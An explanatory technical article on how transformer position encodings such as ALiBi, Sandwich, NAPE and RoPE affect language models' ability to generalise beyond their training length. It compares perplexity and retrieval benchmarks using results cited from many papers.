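# Learned relative position encodings and generalisation beyond the training length

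## How attention represents word order, and what changes beyond the training length

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (a token is a word, part of a word or a digit), and its central operation, attention, combines information from different tokens. Attention alone does not account for the order of the tokens. Designers therefore add a position encoding to supply the order, and most encodings now in use do this through the distance between two tokens. Some encodings follow a fixed formula, while others contain numbers that the model learns in training.

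Models are trained on sequences up to a maximum length, the training horizon, but users often want to use them on longer ones. Length generalisation, which many papers call length extrapolation, means keeping accuracy on sequences longer than any in training. More training on long text helps, but it is slow and takes a lot of memory. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leading models use on the order of a trillion tokens in a separate long-context stage. A position encoding that carried over from short sequences to long ones would remove one reason for this extra training.

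### The attention score

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. In each layer the model holds a vector xᵢ for the token at position i. It multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and gets a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The attention score says how strongly token i attends to token j, that is, how well the query of i matches the key of j:

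s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and the division by √d keeps them in a range where training still works well. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m))

output(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) vⱼ

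An attention head is one such calculation with its own three matrices. The original model ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, which lets different heads pick up different relations between tokens. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i. Later tokens therefore get zero weight, and each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

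### Why attention needs help with order

Without a mask or position encoding, attention gives each token the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". If the query of "bites" scores 2 with the key of "dog", 0 with its own key and 1 with the key of "man", the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Swapping the nouns doesn't change the three vectors or their scores, so the weighted sum for "bites" has the same terms in a different order. The same is true for each noun. The rest of the layer processes every token separately with the same function, so no later step can recover who bit whom.

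The causal mask breaks this symmetry. In "dog bites man", the word "bites" can now attend only to "dog" and itself, with weights 0.88 and 0.12. In "man bites dog", it can attend only to "man" and itself, with weights 0.73 and 0.27. A masked transformer can therefore infer order without explicit position encoding, an arrangement known as NoPE. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) that the first layer of such a model can in principle recover the exact position of every token. For example, a head could spread its weight evenly over the t visible tokens. The start-of-text marker would then get a weight of 1/t, which determines t.

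### Absolute and relative encodings

An absolute position encoding gives each position its own vector pᵢ and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. Leaving out the factor √d, the first-layer score becomes

s(i, j) = ((xᵢ + pᵢ)Wq) · ((xⱼ + pⱼ)Wk)

where Wq and Wk are the learned matrices for queries and keys. Multiplied out, this has four terms: one compares content with content, two mix content with position, and one depends on the two positions only. Nothing in the formula makes positions 7 and 4 behave like positions 107 and 104. The model has to learn that regularity from examples.

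The position vectors can come from a formula or from a learned table. Vaswani and colleagues tried both, using sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths as the formula, and translation quality was nearly identical. They chose the waves partly because these might extrapolate to longer sequences. They hoped for this because, for any fixed offset, the vector at the later position is a linear function of the vector at the earlier one, so a head could learn to attend by offset. *Length Extrapolation of Transformers*, a survey by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2023), reports that later researchers found the sinusoidal encoding extrapolates poorly.

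A learned table fails more abruptly. If training sequences are at most 512 tokens long, the table has 512 trained rows and none for token 513. An engineer could allocate extra rows in advance, but no training example would update them, so they would keep their random starting values. GPT-3 used a learned table, which Kazemnejad and colleagues give as the reason such models have a fixed context window.

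A relative position encoding makes the score depend on the distance i − j. The simplest version adds a number, here called the distance bias, to the content score:

s(i, j) = (xᵢWq) · (xⱼWk) + b(i − j)

ALiBi, for instance, sets b to a fixed penalty that grows in proportion to distance. RoPE instead encodes distance by rotating queries and keys through angles proportional to their positions. With either method, tokens 10,007 and 10,004 have the same relative position as tokens 7 and 4, and there is no maximum position.

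A model trained on sequences of at most 512 tokens still sees only distances from 0 to 511, while the first and last tokens of a 2,000-token text are 1,999 steps apart. If b is a plain table, it has no trained entries for distances beyond 511, just as an absolute table has none for positions beyond the training length. If b is a formula, it returns a number for distance 1,999, but the rest of the model was not trained at that distance and may not handle the number well. Even the longest distances within the training range get little training, because a 512-token sequence contains 511 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at distance 511.

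One early remedy was to clip distances. Zhao and colleagues describe a relative scheme from 2018 in which every distance beyond a chosen limit shares the limit's vector, so the model has a learned vector for any distance. The drawback is that tokens 600 and 6,000 steps back get the same vector if both are past the limit, so the encoding doesn't show which is farther away.

### Three changes that arrive together

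An input longer than those used in training has new positions, new distances between tokens, and more tokens to divide attention among. Experiments often change all three at once, though their effects can be separated.

Numbering the tokens of a short sentence from 10,000 upwards tests how a model handles unfamiliar position numbers without changing anything else. A purely relative encoding passes by construction, because the distances between tokens stay the same, but an absolute encoding may fail. Some researchers have also shifted all position numbers by a random offset during training, so that a model with an absolute encoding cannot rely on particular positions.

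The distance between related tokens can change even when sequence length does not. For example, a model trained on related tokens at most 50 positions apart can be tested on related tokens 300 positions apart, with sequence length unchanged. Distance generalisation means staying accurate in such a test. A model may have it without length generalisation, or the reverse.

Softmax attention weights add up to 1 however many tokens there are, so irrelevant text takes a share of the weight even when the relevant token keeps its score. This effect is called attention dilution. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model*, that attention spreads out as the context grows, and that models without position encodings also degrade in this way past the training range. Adding filler to isolate dilution takes care, because the filler itself lies at distances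 not seen in training unless the encoding clips them. A fall in accuracy on long inputs is therefore weak evidence against a position encoding until the experiment has ruled out dilution.

### How researchers measure success

The oldest measure is perplexity, which scores how badly a model predicts the next token. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is popular largely because researchers can compute it on any text without writing questions or answers.

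Retrieval tests are more direct. The needle-in-a-haystack test hides one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks the model for its content. In the version of Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, the needle gives a "special magic number" for some keyword, and the haystack consists of essays or of the same few sentences repeated. Their benchmark, RULER, adds harder variants, for a total of 13 tasks at lengths from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens:

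- retrieval with several needles, in the hardest case with a haystack made up entirely of other needles;
- variable tracking, where statements such as X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 lie scattered through the text and the model must name every variable that holds a given value;
- aggregation, which asks for the most frequent words in a long list;
- question answering, with the paragraph that contains the answer placed among distractors.

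A model gets credit if the right answers appear in its output. Its effective length is the greatest length at which its average score still beats that of Llama2-7B, an older open model, at 4,000 tokens. The 17 models in the 2024 RULER study had advertised context windows of 32,000 tokens or more and were nearly perfect on the plain needle test, but only half of them stayed above the threshold on the full benchmark at 32,000 tokens.

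Studies of small models on artificial tasks usually report exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right. Kazemnejad and colleagues used it for tasks such as copying, sorting and addition, with training lengths up to 20 and test lengths up to 40. Exact match falls as answers get longer, even if accuracy per token stays the same. A model that copies each token correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets 82% of 20-token answers entirely right, 67% of 40-token answers and 13% of 200-token answers. A gradual fall in exact match therefore does not always mean that the model has trouble beyond the training length, but a sudden collapse at that length usually does.

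Liu and colleagues use the difference between these measures to separate two claims that papers often treat as one. Weak extrapolation means that perplexity stays steady as the text gets longer. Strong extrapolation means that the model can still solve tasks that require the long text. Their example of weak extrapolation is StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones and drops everything between. Its perplexity stays steady on very long streams, but the model can't retrieve a needle from the dropped text.

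### Why perplexity can stay flat

The reason is that few tokens depend on distant text. Qiao and colleagues measured this on 10,000 government reports, nearly all cut to 32,768 tokens. They looked for tokens that a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicts well from the whole preceding text but with a loss more than 2 nats higher from a local context of 4,096 tokens. A loss of L nats means the model gave the right token a probability of e⁻ᴸ. Only 1.42% of tokens met both conditions.

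The example below assumes a model that does not use anything more than 4,096 tokens back. Its losses are invented for illustration, but the shares are measured.

| Tokens | Share | Loss using the whole text | Loss using the last 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on distant text | 1.42% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| All others | 98.58% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average loss | | 1.979 | 2.021 |
| Perplexity | | 7.23 | 7.55 |

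On the tokens that matter, the probability of the right answer drops from 61% to 3%, while perplexity rises by 4%. Because the second model always works from the same amount of text, its perplexity will stay at about 7.55 from 32,000 tokens to a million.

Assuming that all other tokens stay the same is a simplification. Some gain a little from distant text, which would widen the gap. Others do slightly better without it. In the same reports, 25.2% of tokens were easy for the reference model and had a lower loss with the local context alone.

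*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) extends the averaging argument with a proof about copying bit strings. The proof covers transformers with most common position encodings, including RoPE. If such a model copies some infinite string with complete certainty at every length, then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly. The log-perplexity of these failures approaches zero as the strings grow, although exact match would score each of them zero.

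*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared nine language models on perplexity and on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. The correlation was −0.18, where a useful measure would come close to −1. It became −0.96 when perplexity was computed only over the tokens that depend on distant text. Nine models is a small sample, and they came from different families, whose perplexities differ for reasons unrelated to length. In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024), however, lower perplexity generally went with better task performance among methods that compute attention exactly. Perplexity is probably a fair guide when the models are otherwise alike and none of them cuts off the distant text.

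Something close to the calculation above happens in practice when a model does lose the distant text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that LLaMA2, which has a window of 4,096 tokens, reached a perplexity comparable to that of models built for long contexts, although it cannot handle long texts. The paper suggests that perplexity mainly reflects how well a model predicts nearby text. This would also explain why ALiBi's perplexity stays low on long inputs, since its penalty makes a model concentrate on nearby tokens.

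## Fixed penalties on distance: ALiBi

ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, is about the simplest distance bias possible. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, left out position vectors altogether and instead subtracted a penalty from every attention score:

s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m(i − j)

The slope m is a fixed number that differs from head to head. With n heads, the slopes form a geometric sequence whose first term and ratio are both 2^(−8/n), so eight heads have slopes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., 1/256. For a token 100 positions back, the penalty subtracts 50 from the attention score in the steepest head and 0.39 in the gentlest, so some heads attend to the last few tokens and others to several hundred.

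The penalty has no learned parameters. Press and colleagues tried trainable slopes, but those models extrapolated poorly, so they tried about ten sets by hand and kept the one above. The best sets had slopes between 0 and 1, with more of them close to 0, though even random slopes sometimes did well. Press and colleagues reused the same set on other datasets without retuning it.

### The original experiments

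Press and colleagues trained a 247-million-parameter model with ALiBi on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of English Wikipedia, in sequences of 512 tokens. Its perplexity was 19.73 on inputs of 512 tokens, 18.40 on inputs of 3,072 and 18.31 on inputs of 15,512. With the sinusoidal encoding, the same model's perplexity rose from 20.05 at 512 tokens to 406 at 15,512. At 3,072 tokens, the ALiBi model also had lower perplexity than a sinusoidal model trained on sequences of that length, which scored 18.67 and took almost twice as long to train.

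"Train Short, Test Long" also reports results for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 461 gigabytes of text. An ALiBi model trained on inputs of 1,024 tokens reached a perplexity of 8.92 on inputs of 2,048. A sinusoidal model trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens for the same number of hours reached 9.01 and needed more memory. With the same number of training updates, the sinusoidal model did better than the ALiBi model, at 8.83. The benefit of longer inputs also peaked early in models of this size. An ALiBi model trained on inputs of 512 tokens improved from 9.79 at 512 to 9.30 at 1,024, then worsened to 9.54 at 2,048.

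An appendix to the same paper explains how perplexity could fall on longer inputs even if the model made no use of the extra text. The main experiments cut the test text into separate chunks, so the first tokens of each chunk have almost no context. About a fifth of predictions have fewer than 100 tokens of context in chunks of 512 tokens, compared with about 3% in chunks of 3,072. Press and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a window that slides forward one token at a time, which gives every prediction as much context as the window allows. The results below are for the WikiText-103 model trained on 512-token inputs.

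| Input length | Perplexity, separate chunks | Perplexity, sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 19.73 | 17.98 |
| 1,024 | 18.81 | 17.92 |
| 1,536 | 18.50 | 18.2 |
| 2,048 | 18.48 | 18.28 |
| 3,072 | 18.40 | 18.3 |

With sliding-window evaluation, giving ALiBi six times as much context makes its perplexity slightly worse. Press and colleagues concluded that ALiBi might not be using contexts longer than those in training. It still did much better than the sinusoidal model, whose perplexity rose from 18.35 to 360 in the same test.

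### How far the gentlest head reaches

Suppose that all content scores are equal, so that only the penalty matters. A token at distance t then gets a weight proportional to e^(−mt). For the gentlest slope, 1/256, the weights over an endless text add up to

Σₜ e^(−t/256) = 1 / (1 − e^(−1/256)) ≈ 256.5

A token at distance 0 counts as 1 in this sum, and the whole text, however long, adds up to only about 256. The share of the weight beyond a distance T is e^(−T/256), which is 13.5% beyond 512 tokens, 1.8% beyond 1,024 and 0.03% beyond 2,048. Heads with steeper penalties have a much shorter reach.

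| Slope | Total weight, in tokens | Nearest tokens that hold 99% of it | Penalty at distance 10,240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 10 | 5,120 |
| 1/16 | 16.5 | 74 | 640 |
| 1/256 | 256.5 | 1,179 | 40 |

The penalty also reduces attention dilution. Suppose all tokens have equal scores before any penalty. Without a penalty, lengthening the text from 512 to 10,240 tokens divides each token's share of attention by 20. In the ALiBi head with the weakest penalty, the total weight before normalisation rises only from 222 to 256.5, so a nearby token keeps 86% of its former share.

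Content scores vary in practice, and a key that matches the query well can make up for its distance. At distance 10,240, it needs a content score 40 higher than an ordinary token's to match the total score of an ordinary token at distance 0. Since the softmax exponentiates scores, this advantage corresponds to a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, in attention weight. To get half of the head's attention against a text of ordinary tokens, the key needs an advantage of about 45.5.

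### Why perplexity stays stable

*Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (Chi et al., 2022) compares ALiBi with windowed attention, in which each token can attend only to the last w tokens. Information can still travel further than w, because a token in the second layer attends to tokens that already carry information from up to w tokens back. With R layers, the limit is about wR tokens. If training sequences are longer than that, the extra tokens in a longer input are too far back to affect the prediction.

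Chi and colleagues trained 12-layer models on 512-token sequences of ArXiv papers. With a window of 100, perplexity stayed level, at 7.04 on inputs of 512 tokens and 7.02 on inputs of 8,192. With a window of 160 it rose from 6.41 to 67.5, and with a window of 320 from 6.04 to 202. The limit wR doesn't fully explain this, since for a window of 100 it is 1,200 tokens, well over the training length of 512. They therefore used gradients to measure how strongly each input token affects the prediction, and defined the empirical receptive field as the number of most recent tokens that account for 99% of the total effect. It was under 512 tokens for the window of 100 and 1,024 tokens for the window of 160. When they retrained the model with a window of 160 on sequences of 1,024 tokens, its perplexity stayed at 6.2 on inputs from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

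On this account, a model copes with longer inputs when its training length covers its receptive field. ALiBi, which acts as a window with soft edges, fits this account reasonably well. In the same experiments, its perplexity rose from 5.57 at 512 tokens to 5.94 at 2,048, then levelled off at 5.95 for both 4,096 and 8,192. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, because the head with the smallest slope puts some weight on distances just past 512, which did not occur in training, and almost none past 2,048.

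Chi and colleagues also designed an encoding with a longer reach, called Sandwich. It keeps only the part of the sinusoidal encoding that compares one position with another, a sum of 64 cosines:

pᵢ · pⱼ = Σₖ cos((i − j) / 10000^(2k/128)), for k = 1 to 64

Subtracting 64 makes the bias zero at distance 0, and dividing by a number that varies by head sets its strength. This number is 8 in the head with the weakest penalty. The penalty grows roughly with the logarithm of distance, much like that of KERPLE, an encoding that learns its parameters in training. At distance 10,240, the head with the weakest penalty subtracts about 8, while ALiBi subtracts 40.

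After training on 512-token sequences of ArXiv papers, Sandwich had a perplexity of 5.27 at 512 tokens, 5.02 at 2,048 and 5.28 at 8,192. ALiBi's perplexities at the same lengths were 5.25, 5.58 and 5.58. Chi and colleagues scored the same tokens at every length and changed only the amount of preceding text, so the drop to 5.02 means that Sandwich used text beyond the training length. On web pages, however, Sandwich's perplexity at 8,192 tokens was 24.7, worse than the 23.5 it had at 512 tokens and the 23.5 ALiBi had at 8,192.

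Qin, Zhong and Deng (2023), in *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*, looked for a general rule about which penalties keep perplexity stable. Let b(t) be the exponential of the bias at distance t, which is the factor by which the bias multiplies a token's weight. Their condition is that the sum of b(t) over all distances must be finite:

Σₜ b(t) < ∞

The proof assumes that queries, keys and values have bounded length. Content can then multiply a token's weight by at most a constant, so if the sum of b(t) is finite, the total attention weight is finite too. The tail of a convergent sum tends to zero, so dropping all tokens beyond a large enough distance hardly changes the output, and the head behaves like one with a finite window.

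ALiBi meets the condition, because its sum is the geometric series above. Qin and colleagues also tested penalties close to the boundary, training on 512 tokens and testing on up to 9,216. With b(t) = 1/t², whose sum is finite, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 24.25 to 21.90. With b(t) = 1/t, whose sum is infinite, it rose from 24.67 to 58.46, and on a larger collection of Wikipedia articles and books it rose from 17.91 to 204. With 1/(t ln t), whose sum is also infinite but grows extremely slowly, perplexity on the larger collection rose from 17.90 to 133. Both of these last two penalties favour nearby tokens, so a preference for recent text is not enough to prevent the rise.

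These runs suggest that the condition is necessary, but Qin and colleagues proved only that it is sufficient for window-like behaviour. Sandwich is evidence against its being necessary. Qin and colleagues list Sandwich among the encodings that meet the condition, apparently by mistake. The sum of sixty-four cosines is never less than −64, so the penalty in Sandwich's gentlest head never exceeds 16, every b(t) is at least e⁻¹⁶, and the sum of b(t) is infinite. Yet in their WikiText-103 runs, Sandwich had a lower perplexity at 9,216 tokens (23.26) than at 512 (24.76), so a penalty can evidently fail the condition and still work over the lengths that people test.

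### Does a bias defined at every distance have to generalise?

*Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (2025) argues that ALiBi should extrapolate because, unlike a learned table, it has a bias for every distance. Beyond the training length, the bias keeps falling in the same way, so the attention function the model learned should extend to those distances by continuity.

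Continuity is not enough to support the argument. It guarantees that a small change in the bias makes a small change in the output, but in the head with the smallest slope, the bias goes from −2 at distance 512 to −40 at distance 10,240. Chi and colleagues also have direct evidence against the argument. They gave every head the same slope, trained on 512 tokens as before, and measured perplexity on ArXiv papers.

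| Slope in every head | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.45 | 9.20 | 9.21 |
| 1/4 | 6.65 | 7.01 | 7.08 |
| 1/16 | 5.85 | 8.66 | 8.66 |
| 1/64 | 5.60 | 25.4 | 31.8 |
| 1/256 | 5.70 | 55.4 | 96.0 |
| ALiBi's usual mixture | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.95 |

All six biases are linear and defined at every distance. The steep ones are stable but predict badly because the model attends to so little text. The gentle ones predict well at the training length but fail beyond it.

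The row for 1/256 also shows a gap in the convergence condition. The sum for that slope is finite, about 256.5, so the theorem applies, but the model still breaks down. The theorem guarantees that some finite window is enough, but that window may be longer than any training sequence. The receptive-field account adds the missing requirement that training must cover the window. Together, the two results suggest that ALiBi copes with long inputs because it gives distant tokens too little weight for their unfamiliar distances to do much harm.

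The unfamiliar penalties probably still do some harm. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) tests a method of exposing a model during training to penalties that would otherwise first appear on long inputs. With this method, ALiBi improved on every task tested, although the sinusoidal and rotary encodings gained more.

### What a static penalty costs

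If distant tokens stop affecting a model's predictions, its perplexity can stay level at almost any input length. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) reports a perplexity of 23.87 for an ALiBi model at 512 tokens and 22.84 at 65,536. Such a model does worse, however, when the answer is far back in the input.

ALiBi's penalty is static and depends only on distance. Suppose a contract defines a term on its first page and uses it 10,240 tokens later. The head with the weakest penalty subtracts 40 from the definition's attention score, and it subtracts the same amount from the score of the irrelevant sentence next to it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, also criticises fixed biases for not adapting to the positional relationships of a particular task. Chi and colleagues give the example of parity, where the model must decide whether a string of bits contains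 an even or odd number of ones. Every bit matters equally, so any preference for recent bits is a handicap.

In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval in three public language models that use ALiBi: BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT, all trained on 2,048-token sequences. They ran a needle-in-a-haystack test, hiding a password in a long text and tracking accuracy as its distance from the question grew. A score of 1 means perfect accuracy at every distance. The models scored 0.44 to 0.62 within the training length, and 0.05 to 0.10 from there to 4,096 tokens. On an easier test, with the password at the start of some filler text, scores fell from 0.77–1.00 to 0.21–0.51 over the same two ranges.

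Numerical rounding is one possible cause, but it turns out not to matter much. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough attention weight rounds to zero. For tokens with a content score of zero, Schröder and colleagues calculate that this happens at a distance of 124 in BLOOM's steepest head and 22,358 in its gentlest. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that at any fixed precision an ALiBi head gives weight only to tokens within a finite window. To test whether rounding matters, Schröder and colleagues trained models of 148 million parameters with a floor under the bias, so that the penalty alone could not push a weight to zero. The password score beyond the training length was 0.13 both with and without the floor, presumably because the weights that rounding removed were too small to be useful.

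Schröder and colleagues replaced the distance in ALiBi's penalty with its logarithm and chose new slopes to match. These changes raised the password score beyond the training length from 0.13 to 0.67, and the score on the easier test from 0.05 to 0.80. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the tests went only to twice the training length. Because the logarithmic penalty is also static, the improvement means that much of ALiBi's difficulty at these lengths comes from its penalty being linear. A static penalty that flattens out penalises distant tokens far less, but it still treats relevant and irrelevant tokens at the same distance alike.

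One defence of ALiBi is that content can outweigh a small penalty. At distance 512, the head with the weakest penalty subtracts only 2 from the attention score, which a good match should easily overcome. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) gives an example from a small model on an induction task, where the model has to find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what followed it. The paper's measure of what position alone can achieve was zero for every encoding, but a two-layer ALiBi model scored 0.84 on length generalisation by matching content.

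Information can also reach a token indirectly, from one layer to the next. Schröder and colleagues suspect that their models relied on this, because retrieval got worse when they removed layers.

The other main reply is that favouring recent tokens suits language. Only a small share of tokens need distant text, and a model that starts with this preference doesn't have to learn it. The original experiments partly support this. On WikiText-103, ALiBi beat the sinusoidal encoding even at the training length, with a perplexity of 19.73 against 20.05. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on far more data and on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the two were level at 9.16 and 9.15. The built-in preference seems to help mostly when data is scarce.

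These replies make ALiBi a sensible default for predicting ordinary text. They are less convincing for very long inputs, because the penalty grows with distance without limit, while a token's content can raise its attention score only by a limited amount.

### Heads and layers without a penalty

One compromise is to penalise distance in only some heads. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) does this with NAPE, which combines NoPE and ALiBi. In each layer, half of the heads have an ALiBi penalty and track local order, while the other half have no position encoding and can match content at any distance. Hard-ALiBi, an earlier design, also leaves some heads without a penalty.

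The ALiBi half of NAPE helps with local order. In one task, the model must name the token two places back. After training on sequences of up to 64 tokens, a model without position encoding got 99.9% right at 64 tokens and 9.7% at 4,096. A model with NAPE got 100% at both lengths.

Leaving half the heads without a distance penalty helps with retrieval, but only up to a certain length. When given a long list of keys and values and asked for the values of four keys, a NAPE model trained on sequences of 64 tokens answered 97.8% of cases correctly at 4,096 tokens and 80.2% at 16,384, but only 3% at 65,536. Vasylenko and colleagues report that models with ALiBi in every head handle this task up to 4,096 tokens and then degrade because of their limited span.

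Results were worse for language models. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a 420-million-parameter model with NAPE and an ordinary softmax on 2,048-token sequences, then ran two of RULER's needle tests. On the easier test, it scored 99.4% at 2,048 tokens, 94.2% at 4,096 and 11.4% at 8,192. On the harder one, its score fell from 100% at 2,048 tokens to 4.8% at 4,096.

The likely reason is attention dilution in the heads without a penalty. When the same researchers replaced the softmax with a function that adjusts to input length and can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, the score on the easier test was 97.4% at 16,384 tokens. The score on the harder test improved to 83.2% at 4,096 tokens but still fell to 25.4% at 8,192.

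Other designs handle position differently in different layers. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) describes several models, including SWAN-GPT, that use a rotary encoding in some layers and restrict those layers to a local window on long inputs. The remaining layers have no position encoding and attend to the whole text. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) traces the distance information in these global layers to the local layers, which blend each token's vector with those of its neighbours. Nearby tokens end up with similar vectors, and the global layers then tend to score them higher. The result is a recency bias that no formula imposes. Its strength varies from head to head, and the paper does not yet fully explain how it weakens with depth and sequence length.

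## Rotary encodings and angles not seen in training

RoPE encodes distance by rotating queries and keys, with no built-in penalty for distance. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and most open language models now use it. Like ALiBi, it defines a score for every distance, but an unmodified RoPE model usually fails soon after inputs exceed its training length. Much of the research on long contexts is an attempt to fix this.

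### How rotation encodes distance

Suppose that a query and a key have only two entries each, so that each is an arrow in a plane. The query has length |q| and direction α, and the key has length |k| and direction β. RoPE turns the query at position i through an angle iθ and the key at position j through jθ, where θ is a fixed angle per token. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so after rotation it is

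|q| |k| cos((α + iθ) − (β + jθ)) = |q| |k| cos((i − j)θ + α − β)

The score depends on the positions only through i − j. If θ is 0.1 radians, the vectors for tokens 7 and 4 rotate by 0.7 and 0.4 radians, and those for tokens 10,007 and 10,004 rotate by 1,000.7 and 1,000.4. The difference is 0.3 in both cases, so the same two vectors get the same score. The directions α and β come from the learned query and key matrices, so a head can learn to score a particular distance highest. With α − β = −0.3, for example, the score peaks three tokens back.

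Real heads have more entries, often 64 or 128. RoPE splits them into d/2 pairs and turns each pair at its own speed, θₙ = b^(−2n/d) radians per token, with n running from 0 to d/2 − 1. The number b is called the base, and Su and colleagues set it to 10,000. The full score is a sum of waves:

s(i, j) = (1/√d) Σₙ |qₙ| |kₙ| cos((i − j)θₙ + φₙ)

Here φₙ is the angle between query and key in pair n before any rotation. The wavelength of a pair is the number of tokens it needs for a full turn:

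λₙ = 2π / θₙ = 2π b^(2n/d)

With 128 entries and a base of 10,000, the fastest pair has a wavelength of 6.28 tokens and the slowest one of about 54,400.

Su and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the score that tends to fall with distance, and presented this long-term decay as an advantage. But a falling upper bound doesn't force the scores to fall. In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) fed a small RoPE model sequences of one repeated token, so that differences in content could not affect the scores. The scores, averaged over layers and heads, fell over nearby tokens and then rose again towards the start of the text.

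### Slow pairs and the critical dimension

Over a training length of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns through only 27 degrees. On an input of 8,192 tokens it reaches 54 degrees, and the angles between 27 and 54 degrees did not occur in training. The fastest pair completes 652 turns in training, so longer distances produce no new angles for it.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, count how many of a head's d dimensions belong to pairs that complete at least one turn. A pair does so if 2π b^(2n/d) is at most the training length T. Solving for n gives what they call the critical dimension:

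d_crit = 2 ⌈(d/2) log_b(T / 2π)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Llama 2 has a head size of 128, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096, so T / 2π is 651.9, and its logarithm to base 10,000 is 0.7035. Multiplying by 64 gives 45.03, which rounds up to 46 pairs, or 92 dimensions. The other 36 dimensions never complete a turn.

| Pair | Wavelength in tokens | Turns within 4,096 tokens | Turns within 8,192 tokens |
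|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.28 | 652 | 1,304 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.004 | 2.01 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| 55 | 17,206 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

The formula is only a rough guide to which pairs will meet unfamiliar angles. Pair 45 completes a full turn within the training length with just 16 tokens to spare. It reaches its last angles only between tokens at opposite ends of a full-length sequence, so the model sees few examples of them. *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a 2026 review, describes the dimensions past the limit as more prone to unfamiliar angles, which seems as strong as the claim should be. The number of pairs that never complete a turn also depends on the base. In an example in *CoPE* (2026), it is 29 of 64, which matches a base of 500,000 and a training length of 8,192.

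In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA 7B, which has a training length of 2,048. Its perplexity on books was 7.20 at that length and over 1,000 at 4,096. They note that such a model cannot answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900, although a distance of 100 tokens is well inside the training range. This is probably because the softmax normalises scores across all tokens, so unnaturally high scores for distant tokens take weight away from near ones.

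To see how high the scores could go, Chen, Wong and colleagues fitted a sum of RoPE's waves to random points between −1 and 1, at distances from 0 to 2,048. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it. Slow waves have almost the same shape over a small part of a turn, so waves with large coefficients of opposite sign can cancel each other. At greater distances their shapes differ and they no longer cancel. Adding a penalty on large coefficients kept the values outside the range comparable to those inside. The experiment used random points, not scores from a trained model.

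Liu, Yan and colleagues measured attention scores in Llama 2 models fine-tuned with larger rotary bases. The contribution from the first 92 dimensions stayed fairly stable at all distances, while that from the last 36 varied widely. Perplexity rose once the input passed the length their theory predicts.

### Why fast pairs can't replace slow ones

Fast pairs repeat their angles, so they stay within the range seen in training but can't show which of two distant tokens is farther away. In the fastest pair, distances of 3 and 713 tokens differ by 710 radians, or almost exactly 113 turns, so their angles are nearly the same. A slow pair can order such distances because its angle grows steadily over thousands of tokens, but slow pairs are also the ones that reach new angles on long inputs.

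Several fast pairs together could in principle identify a long distance, as the hands of a clock together identify a time. But the model would have to learn a rule for reading combinations of angles and apply it to combinations that did not occur in training. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) states that, in practice, models with RoPE generalise reliably only to distances seen during training.

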